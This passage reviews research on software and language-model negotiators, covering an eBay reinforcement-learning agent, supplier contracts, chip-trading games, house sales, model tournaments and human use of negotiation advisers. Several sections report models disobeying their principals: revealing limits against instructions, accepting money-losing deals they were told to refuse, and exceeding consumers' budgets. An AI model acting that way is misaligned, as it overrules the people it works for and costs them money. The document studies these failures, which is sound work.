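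Much of this gain may have come from the people on the other side. The sum is fixed, so a responder who accepts 35 instead of 40 loses exactly what the program gains. The two sides together gain only if the program causes fewer refusals. A seller who used the later version would also charge men and women different prices, which customers might resent if they found out.

Training a program on human play can also help the other side. In Colored Trails, players need chips of particular colours to cross a board and can trade for them. Ficici and Pfeffer trained agents on records of people playing the game. Lin and Kraus report that these agents did about as well as human players and brought the other players high scores. Gal and colleagues trained a program to predict which trades a person would accept, and it earned more than human players and programs using standard game-theoretic solutions.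 A program designed for an opponent who calculates perfectly may miss trades that a person would accept, or propose ones that a person would refuse.

### When people know that they face a machine

Some of these experiments may have measured how people treat other people rather than how they treat software. Lin and colleagues didn't tell participants that they were facing a program, and AutONA's opponents couldn't tell which negotiator was the program. Kraus and colleagues had the impression that players in the fishing dispute rarely realized they were facing one, though they didn't test this systematically. A firm that tells customers they are dealing with software may get different results.

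In an experiment by van Wissen and others, cited by Lin and colleagues, people offered less to computer agents than to other people. But the ultimatum experiment described earlier found that people refuse unfair offers less often when they come from a computer than from a person. Disclosing that a negotiator is a program could therefore help it when it makes offers and hurt it when it receives them. In ordinary haggling, where both sides make offers, these results don't show which effect would be larger.

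In an experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, which Vahidov and colleagues describe, people conceded more to computer agents that expressed anger than to ones that expressed happiness, even though they knew the agents were computers. A program may express anger because it is near its limit, as a person might, or because its designer has learned that anger brings concessions. A buyer who can't tell which of these is true has good reason to ignore the anger.

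Disclosure can also be compatible with an efficient market. Lin and Kraus report that in Grossklags and Schmidt's study of a double auction, where many buyers and sellers post prices at the same time, prices reached the efficient level when the human traders knew that programs were taking part. But a trader in such a market can usually ignore who posted a price, while someone negotiating a long contract has to decide whether to believe the other side's promises. Lin and Kraus write that trust is especially important when the other side's behaviour is hard to predict, so mistrust of software could do more harm in contract negotiations.

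Some mistrust is sensible because a customer doesn't know whether a company's program looks for trades that help both sides or for the highest price the customer will accept. The best-known trained bargainer from before language models did the latter.

### An eBay agent trained on simulated people

Green and Plunkett (2022), in *The Science of the Deal*, trained an agent to bargain on eBay as a buyer or seller. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards based on the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more.

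Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explain why a software agent can't learn to bargain just by playing against itself, as a chess program can learn chess. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent is safe against everybody. Bargainers can both lose by failing to agree, and a seller may face several buyers. The best strategy therefore depends on how the other side behaves, so the agent has to learn how people behave.

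The agent would have needed millions of negotiations to learn, far more than the researchers could conduct on eBay. They instead trained a neural network on the records that Backus and colleagues had studied. The network learned to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how the other side responds. The agent then bargained with this simulation, facing millions of artificial opponents in a couple of days.

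As a buyer, the agent opened lower than people do and bargained for longer. As a seller, it rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who opens near the list price has shown a willingness to pay more, and a refusal suggests that the seller's price is firm. After a refusal, buyers often paid the full price. Human sellers tended to ignore the information in a generous first offer.

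An example shows when refusing a generous offer makes sense. Suppose an item is listed at $100, a buyer offers $90, and the seller could otherwise expect to get $80 from somebody else later. If the buyer will respond to a refusal by either paying $100 or leaving, and p is the chance of paying, the seller should refuse if

100p + 80(1 − p) > 90

which means that p must be above 50 percent. A seller who has good evidence that p is higher and accepts $90 anyway gives up money. This might still be the right choice if a quick sale saves enough trouble, as it could for a cheap item.

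In the simulation, the agent bought more items than human buyers did, at lower prices, and sold more items than human sellers did, at higher prices. The 2023 article gives no percentages for these gains. Green and Plunkett also found that simple rules derived from the agent's behaviour achieved most of the improvement. A person could follow such rules without handing the bargaining to software, so the result is evidence of a human weakness that advice might correct.

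All of this depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. The records show whether a buyer attached a message to an offer but not what it said, so the simulation couldn't distinguish a polite request from a rude one. It also had little basis for predicting how people would react to unusual moves. A real seller would reject an offer of $0, but nobody in the data had made one, so the simulation might have accepted it. The researchers therefore limited the agent to offers that were common in the records.

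Missing information could also make the refusal tactic look more effective than it is. Sellers who turned down generous offers in the original data may have had unusually desirable items, whose buyers would have paid the full price anyway. Green and Plunkett allowed for differences between listings, but only those in the records. Testing the tactic properly would require refusing generous offers on eBay at random and seeing what the buyers did.

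The simulated buyers also couldn't learn from experience. If many real sellers refused every generous offer, buyers would have less reason to make one. They might open lower, and sellers would lose the signal that made refusing worthwhile. The training data came from a market in which most sellers didn't use this tactic.

Green and Plunkett wrote that the agent could be used "to exploit humans in the real world" and to help people make better decisions. When a buyer pays $100 after offering $90, the seller gains $10 and the buyer loses $10, so their joint surplus is unchanged. If the buyer leaves and the item goes to someone who values it less, the joint surplus falls. Some of the agent's extra sales may have been deals that people would have missed, which would have benefited both sides. But the agent's reward depended only on its own side's result, and higher prices and more sales don't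 show how the other side fared.

### Supplier contracts at Walmart

Walmart also runs an autonomous platform that negotiates supplier contracts at a scale that *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes as impractical for human negotiators. Pactum makes the same argument in its sales material, based on cost and the number of contracts. The argument doesn't depend on Walmart's buyers being bad at bargaining, because many small contracts might otherwise not be negotiated at all.

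As in the supply-contract example at the start, a program can be worth using even if it bargains worse than a skilled buyer would. A high agreement rate or a large average saving therefore can't show that the software bargains better than people. The agreement rate may be weak evidence of the program's skill anyway, because a small supplier that depends on Walmart may sign whatever it is offered. To compare the program with its buyers, the firm would have to divide similar contracts between them at random, then count the suppliers who refused as well as those who signed.

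Savings are also a poor measure of whether both sides benefit. Suppose a supplier with a 10,000 contract borrows at 1 percent a month and the retailer borrows at 0.3 percent. Paying the supplier a month earlier is worth 100 to the supplier and costs the retailer 30. If the supplier cuts its price by 60 in return, it gains 40 and the retailer gains 30. If the program instead gets a cut of 150 and gives nothing in return, the retailer gains 150 and the supplier loses 150. The reported savings would be 0.6 percent for the first deal and 1.5 percent for the second, although only the first creates any value.

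## Language-model negotiators compared with people and with rational play

A programmed agent can bargain only over things its designers planned for. A language-model negotiator works from a description of the task in ordinary words, so the same model can trade chips or buy a car. These models learned from human writing and may have picked up human bargaining habits from it.

Some researchers give people and models the same bargaining task. Others pit models against each other or compare them with the best play they can calculate. The results date quickly. By late 2026, the newest models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were at least a generation behind the leading ones, and the models compared directly with people were several generations behind.

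### Trading coloured chips

In the game used in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, three players each start with ten chips of every colour, and there are two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. The other two players respond at the same time, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade.

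Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player gives the second five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.

The 216 people played in groups of three and could earn real money from their gains. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro and of a programmed Bayesian agent. Both language models date from 2024. The Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, then removes the values their answers rule out. The table shows the average share of the maximum surplus that each kind of group reached.

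| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agent | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The maximum is what a coordinator who knew every private value could achieve without leaving any player worse off than at the start. Some of that is unattainable when values are private, so the 41 percent that people missed with three colours does not measure their mistakes. The Bayesian agents' 80 percent is a better benchmark, because the agents had the same information as the people.

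Even that measure favours the Bayesian agent, which assumes that other players will accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. Its copies do accept such trades, while people may refuse one that looks lopsided. The researchers never mixed the groups, so that each total would reflect one kind of player. This allows a clean comparison of joint surplus, but it can't show which kind would have won if they had played together. With two colours, the Bayesian agents' lead over people was also not statistically significant.

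GPT-4o matched people's totals but traded very differently. With three colours, an accepted proposal earned its proposer an average of $1.21 among people, $0.44 for GPT-4o and $3.17 for the Bayesian agent. In these trades, GPT-4o offered about 1.8 chips for each chip it requested, while people stayed close to one for one. This did not reduce the GPT-4o group's total, because whatever one copy gave away another received. A single copy playing against two hard bargainers would probably have given away a good part of its surplus.

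The human habit of trading one for one can waste surplus. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 60 cents to one and 90 cents to the other. The first player would lose 10 cents by swapping one blue chip for one green, so a one-for-one trade fails. Trading three green chips for two blue ones would leave each player 30 cents better off. Some players said afterwards that they had aimed to be fair, but an equal number of chips is a poor measure of fairness when the chips have different values.

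The language models made a cruder mistake by proposing trades that lost them money, although they were instructed never to do so. In games with two colours of chip, the trades that Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed and other copies of it accepted cost the proposer an average of 31 cents. The researchers also tried two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which did worse than GPT-4o. About 90 percent of their offers exchanged one chip for another. Because a game has only nine proposals, trading one chip at a time leaves most of the worthwhile trades undone.

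### Selling a house without noticing who is desperate

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in bargaining over the sale of a house. Both sides knew the asking price, $240,000, and had the same information about the neighbourhood. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models, all from 2024 or 2025, each bargained with a copy of themselves 100 times.

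When people could talk, they settled at a median price of $230,000, halfway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-nano's median was $228,500 and o4-mini's was $226,300. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both settled at $225,000, the seller's limit. These deals were efficient, but an owner who sent GPT-4.1-mini to sell the house would have gained nothing from a deal at the median price. Some models playing sellers revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

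Shah and colleagues also compared how offers moved, by fitting a curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The curve starts flat, steepens and flattens again. The number d is the middle of the range the offers cover, 2b is the total distance they move, a sets how abruptly they move and c sets when. A negotiator who starts stubborn, gives way in the middle and turns stubborn again fits this shape, which the usual formula for programmed agents can't produce. From it they calculated an index of rigidity:

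rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

T is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is roughly the number of rounds in which offers change at two-thirds or more of their maximum rate. The index is near 1 when concessions come in one short burst and near 0 when offers move steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64, while the models playing buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39. Neither pattern is better in itself. The prices are firmer evidence than the index, because the talks lasted only five or six turns and a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any series that short.

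The models also responded little to their own circumstances, which is more worrying. In further versions, Shah and colleagues made one side either strong, with a good alternative and plenty of time, or weak, with a poor alternative and a pressing need to finish. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. The table shows the median prices in thousands of dollars.

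| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini adjusted in the right direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. People concede too much under time pressure in some experiments and too little in others, but these models mostly did not react. Because the alternative to a deal and the time pressure changed together, the results can't show which of the two the models did not respond to.

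Shah and colleagues concluded that better models don't negotiate better. Their evidence is weak because it comes from four small models, and better models did negotiate better in tests that included larger ones.

### Suppliers who face a chatbot

In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), people played suppliers and bargained with a buyer played by a chatbot built on ChatGPT. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be either competitive or collaborative. Business students took part in two experiments and professional negotiators in a third.

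The competitive chatbot got a bigger discount and better payment terms, and it finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative one more, were happier with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again. Suppliers also tended to match the competitive chatbot's tone, using more insistent and intimidating language.

The experiments compared two ways of instructing a chatbot, so they can't show whether a human buyer would have done better than either. They do suggest that the discount would hurt the firm if it needs the same supplier next year, much as it might if a tough human buyer had negotiated it.

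*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) summarises three other comparisons from supply chains. Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers and models play suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns found when two people bargain, but behaved stably only when told the minimum profit to accept. Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found that models prioritised reaching agreement more than people do, which raised efficiency but may have made the division less equal. Kirshner and colleagues (2025) studied contracts for work where one side can't observe the other's effort. People often chose a bonus that depended on trust, while the models preferred incentives that a court could enforce.

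Neither side's choice in the last result is clearly an error. An enforceable contract is safer with a stranger, and a trust-based bonus may work better with a partner who returns favours. A principal who would have chosen the bonus might not want the model to choose the contract, even if that looks more rational.

### Firm openings that still led to deals

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. All five date from 2025 or earlier and are generations behind those of late 2026. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller named the first price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds. In 400 of the 600 cases, some price suited both sides.

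The table covers those 400 cases. The shares of surplus are averages for completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller, giving up 55 percent of its remaining margin with each new offer. If the van's seller followed this average pattern, the asking prices would be about 18,200, then 11,500, 8,500 and 7,100. Despite the absurd-looking opening, the seller would reach a price the buyer can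 accept by the fourth offer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, conceded fastest of all the buyers and ended its talks soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. Despite conceding so quickly, it made the fewest deals, and it also got the smallest share.

People, and the programmed sellers in Montreal, usually lost some deals by being tough. The opponent is one likely reason for the difference, since a human buyer might leave in disgust at 18,200, while most of these models kept talking. It is therefore doubtful that o3's pattern would work on people.

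The link between firmness and success may not be causal. The experiment tested only five models, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done better because they were better at reasoning in general. Every model's instructions also recommended aggressive openings and shrinking concessions, so the experiment can't show how the models would have bargained without that advice. Firmness also had a downside for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded most slowly as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role.

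### Near-universal agreement, reached late

Liang and Xu compared how nine language models bargain with equilibrium play. In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate how many units to trade and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller initially believes the two are equally likely. If they don't agree within ten rounds, both get nothing.

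Two rational players would finish in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer opens, the first offer reveals the level of demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, only a high-demand buyer would accept the first offer, and a low-demand buyer would make a counteroffer that the seller accepts.

The study covers 9,840 negotiations, and the table uses the 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. In the column for surplus after delay, each side's profit shrinks with every extra round.

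| Group of models | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Share of maximum surplus | Share after delay | Money-losing deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Rational play | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

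The bottom group of models is several generations behind those of late 2026, and the top group is at least one generation behind. Overall, 98.9 percent of these negotiations ended in agreement. Because a profitable contract always existed, the high agreement rate is a sign of competence rather than too much eagerness to agree.

The models lost about a third of the surplus to delay, but only because of how Liang and Xu priced it. Each side's instructions included a discount factor, δ, and a deal in round τ was worth

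δ<sup>τ−1</sup> × profit

A deal in round three keeps 81 percent of its value when δ is 0.9 and 16 percent when δ is 0.4. Two programs can get through a round in seconds, so in practice their principals might lose nothing over three rounds. They would lose value if every offer had to wait for a manager's approval. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Models that opened as sellers proposed about 60 units on average, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and wrong for either kind of buyer, so the talks had to continue. Some of the delay also benefited one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and earned 931 to GPT-5-mini's 680.

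Unlike the small models in the house sale, these models responded to time pressure. Buyers took 71 percent of the surplus when the seller was much more impatient, and 40 percent when the buyer was the impatient one, compared with about 91 and 13 percent in equilibrium. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than equilibrium play would, as people do when they split the difference. This benefits an impatient principal at the expense of a patient one.

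Playing a model against a copy of itself can also hide a weakness. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer took 91 percent of the surplus, which could mean that the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. Matches with other companies' models suggested that it is a weak seller. In that role, it kept 34 percent of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21 percent against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Contracts worse than no contract

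Nearly all the money-losing deals in Liang and Xu's main experiment came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which had loss rates of 36 and 20 percent. They were the only models that don't reason through a problem before answering. Both were also in the oldest group of models, so the lack of reasoning may not be the whole explanation, although the third model in that group, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason first and had a rate of 2.9 percent.

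Most of the losers were buyers who paid more than they could expect to earn. Suppose a buyer with an average demand of 40 agrees to pay 2,700 for 60 units. The buyer will probably sell only about 40, for 2,400, an expected loss of 300, although selling all 60 would bring in 3,600. People make this kind of mistake too, but a company could repeat it automatically across thousands of contracts.

All the models had instructions to refuse such deals. Programmed agents rarely have this problem because their acceptance rule compares each offer with a fixed minimum. Adding the same check to a language model would stop most of these losses, provided the minimum is right. Liang and Xu recommend it for weaker models. The strongest models hardly needed it. In 1,440 negotiations between the top models of different companies, three deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

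Bergemann and colleagues ran a harder test, with 200 items for which any deal would lose money for at least one side. The models usually walked away, but when the buyer was o3, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. Neither did so with any other buyer. A model that keeps to its limit in tests against a copy of itself may fail to do so against a more forceful opponent.

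These deals also waste value, unlike the money-losing van sale at 8,300, where the seller gained whatever the buyer lost. Suppose the van's seller needs at least 9,000 and the buyer will pay at most 8,000. At a price of 7,500, the seller loses 1,500 and the buyer gains 500, so together they are 1,000 worse off than with no deal.

Language models have also overspent on consumer purchases. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, cite a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which models bought and sold on behalf of consumers. Some agents exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals, and results differed greatly between models. A person who overspends may have decided that the item was worth it, but an agent that exceeds its budget overrules the consumer, the only person entitled to make that decision.

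### Newer models against a calculated optimum

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models, most of them newer than those in the other studies. Each model negotiated a price 1,800 times against a simulated opponent. The researchers had written the opponent's rules, so they could calculate the best strategy against it. They also tested simple programs that always conceded the same percentage of the remaining distance to their limit. The table shows selected results for cases where a deal was possible, with failed talks counted as zero in the share of surplus.

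| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share of surplus | Result as a percentage of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |

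Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, beat the simple programs. The newer models closed deals at similar rates but took widely different shares of the surplus. Doubao closed almost every deal and took about half the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed nearly as many and took over two-thirds.

The optimal strategy uses the opponent's programming, which no model could see, so the gap between the best models and the optimum isn't all error. But an opponent that follows fixed rules is easier to bargain with than a person who notices what a model is doing. Firmness also didn't always help here. A program that gave up only 1 percent at a time reached fewer deals than the one that gave up 30 percent, and took 27 percent of the surplus.

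The newer models were much better at walking away. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one in about one case out of 600. A few models still made offers that broke their limits or the rules of the game, in up to about 2 percent of negotiations.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the messages the opponent sent with its prices. In some versions the tone reflected the opponent's real attitude, and in others the messages revealed little. The tone never changed the price the opponent had already settled on. All 13 models did worse with the revealing messages, by 0.9 to 6.3 percent of the surplus, although the loss was statistically clear for only nine. A model that ignored the messages should have done equally well in both versions, and one that understood them should have done better with the revealing ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute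 the losses partly to models conceding too much when the opponent sounds warm.

The models' response to an angry seller's tone made useful information harmful, which makes it harder to defend, although responding to tone can be sensible. The loss was smaller when 11 of the models bargained over real Amazon products, perhaps because a known market price gave them a better guide.

### Knowing what the other side wants

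The models that Cosentino and colleagues tested bargained badly even though, unlike people who make the fixed-pie error, they had the other side's priorities right. The models negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers ran the experiment with Qwen3-235B and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025 and generations behind the models of late 2026. In some versions, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted.

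The models' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But when only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a party's ideal deal. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

Sellers tended to use the list as a guide to what to give away. If the buyer badly wanted a luxury interior, they often offered it for nothing, whereas a good bargainer would ask for something in return, such as a higher price. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The bakery would make the same mistake if it learned that the café cared most about 5 a.m. delivery and agreed to it at once without mentioning the payment date.

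Telling the models to plan their trades didn't help. Cosentino and colleagues made both sides write down, before each offer, one thing to give and one thing to ask for in return. Among models that knew each other's priorities, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent and didn't make the deals more efficient. The individual proposals looked sensible, but one side's package often clashed with the other's.

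Knowing the priorities made completed deals more efficient. In the same experiment, the two sides' combined score rose from 1.10 when neither had a list to about 1.17 when both did. But the failure rate rose from 5 to 13 percent. If a failure counts as zero, the averages are about 1.05 and 1.01, so the gain disappears.

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models can have the right information and fail to act on it. They gave models the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude in every round. This closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and the optimum, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. Estimates about the opponent may therefore do little to help a language model unless something else turns them into offers.

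### Prices that follow the first number

In the car sales, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side mentioned and only weakly on how important price was to each side. This looks like human anchoring. It may have hurt the models' scores less than it seems, because price made up only 17 percent of the buyer's score on average.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) varied the opening price directly by having models buy a camera from a seller who opened at either $550 or $520. With the higher opening, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average instead of $432, Gemini 1.0 Pro $470 instead of $455, and Gemini 1.5 Flash $481 instead of $476. The two Pro models paid even less when they made the first offer themselves. All three models are from 2024 or earlier.

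Some of this response may be reasonable, as it may be in people. Oh and colleagues observed another habit that can't be justified this way. In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered $480, then $475, then $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal. People seldom reverse their offers like this.

### Where the eagerness to agree may come from

The sellers' free gifts in the car sales look like a version of the tendency to seek agreement that Kirshner and colleagues found in models. Models may get this tendency from imitating people, but companies also train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which could produce the same behaviour.

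Bergemann and colleagues saw this tendency change during training. They first trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. The researchers then had the models bargain repeatedly with GPT-4.1 and rewarded them according to the results. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the extra surplus.

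Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a money-losing deal. Such a reward does little to teach a model when to refuse. They propose explicitly penalizing models for breaking a limit, training them against more varied opponents, and teaching them to respect their limits before teaching them to seek a larger share.

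## Advice, delegation and telling an agent what one wants

People who use negotiation software still have to decide when to follow its advice, whether to let it act alone and what to tell it about their aims. They can get any of this wrong even if the software bargains perfectly, so some human error may move into these decisions instead of disappearing.

### Students with a bidding adviser

In *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, Aydoğan and Jonker (2023) tested the Pocket Negotiator, a program that advises people while they bargain. 80 students in Turkey and the Netherlands each bargained twice as a job applicant, over six issues that included salary, working hours and a company car. A program called Deniz played the employer. Each student had the Pocket Negotiator's help in only one session, which was the first for about half of them.

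The Pocket Negotiator estimates how good an offer is for each side and plots the efficient deals on a graph. Users can click one of these deals or press a button for a suggested offer. In both sessions, the students had a correct description of the employer's priorities, which few real applicants would have. The table shows their average scores, where 1 is the applicant's ideal contract.

| Students | Without help | With help |
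|---|---|---|
| Computer science (24) | 0.438 | 0.515 |
| Industrial engineering (22) | 0.421 | 0.440 |
| Business (34) | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| All 80 | 0.478 | 0.516 |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but the computer science students were the only separate group with a significant gain. Help raised the scores of 45 students and lowered those of 18. (The paper's total is 44, but its three groups add up to 45.) The business students, who had taken a negotiation course, did better without help than the computer science students did with it. The two groups came from different universities and may have differed in other ways, but training could help at least as much as this kind of software.

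Students averaged 5.9 efficient offers per negotiation with help and about 2.4 without it. Yet they asked for a suggested offer only about twice in ten bids, and some changed the suggestion before sending it. The suggestions came from Deniz, the same agent the students were bargaining against. No student sent every suggestion, which would in effect have had Deniz bargain with itself and would have scored 0.58.

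Departing from the advice wasn't always a mistake, since 16 students scored at least 0.58 with help and 12 did so without it. Some said they would concede more than the program recommended, and Aydoğan and Jonker suspect its suggestions seemed too stubborn. Conceding more to a program like Deniz only lowers the applicant's score, but with a real future boss it might earn some goodwill, which the score doesn't measure. Aydoğan and Jonker report only the applicant's score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice helped or hurt the employer.

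### Adviser, coach or delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared advice with full delegation, using the chip-trading game. They had 243 people play three games each, in groups of three. In each game, all three players could use the same kind of help:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
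- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players chose on every turn whether to use the help. All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that had traded worse than GPT-4o in the earlier chip-trading experiment. With new instructions written for the game, groups made up entirely of this model reached 59.5 percent of the maximum surplus, compared with 53.7 percent for groups of people.

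Afterwards, Zhu and colleagues asked the players which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The table compares their answers with how much each kind of help changed the group's share of the maximum surplus, relative to groups that had no help.

| Help available | Players who preferred it | Change in group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
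| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 percent of players wanted no help. Many of those who chose the adviser liked keeping control. They seem to have preferred a form of help that did almost nothing for the group.

The evidence for the delegate is weaker than it appears in the table. The increase with the delegate was statistically significant on its own, but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. The groups without help also came from the earlier experiment, so they may have differed from the new players in unrecorded ways.

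Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", meaning that people ignore good advice or water it down. Players with an adviser used it for 55 percent of their offers. They changed 29 percent of the offers it gave them, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Fewer than a third of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept somebody else's offer, they kept to their first decision 96 percent of the time.

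However, nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total gains between the adviser and delegate games came from trades that people had proposed without help. The delegate games had more of these trades, and each was worth 16 percent more. AI-assisted offers led to 158 trades in the adviser games and 160 in the delegate games, with about the same average value, so the filter doesn't directly account for most of the gap.

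Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers may have encouraged people to make better offers of their own. But the adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted trades and showed no such effect. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate they couldn't overrule.

The players who turned down help may not have made an error. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them that the model traded better than people, so they had little reason to trust it over their own judgement. The model also took more than ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, and players with an adviser or coach then had to read the response and decide what to do. The studies of time pressure suggest that a hurried player may fall back on a habit such as trading one chip for one.

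There was also little sign that a player gained personally by delegating. In the delegate games, people who never let the delegate make an offer earned 21.8 percent of the maximum surplus on average, slightly more than the 20.1 percent earned by those who did. If the delegates improved everyone's trades, a selfish player could leave the delegating to others and still benefit.

People may delegate to save effort as well as to get better results. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes people's demand for agents as a trade-off between decision quality and effort. One player who liked the delegate said, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." That player could find a delegate worth using even if it earned no more than they would have earned themselves.

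The players also couldn't tell which of the others' offers came from the model. Zhu and colleagues warn that the group's gains might disappear if people knew and became more cautious.

### A confidential go-between after the deal

People were much more willing to follow advice when it came from a neutral program and they already had a deal to fall back on. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people bargain in pairs over a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In one condition, after the two sides had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and drafted a new contract, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

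This is the procedure that Howard Raiffa recommended, with a language model as the third party. Of the 75 pairs who received a draft, 65 (87 percent) adopted it. The draft kept the agreed price in 73 cases and added terms such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Few pairs had settled any such terms on their own. People in this condition rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who had no go-between.

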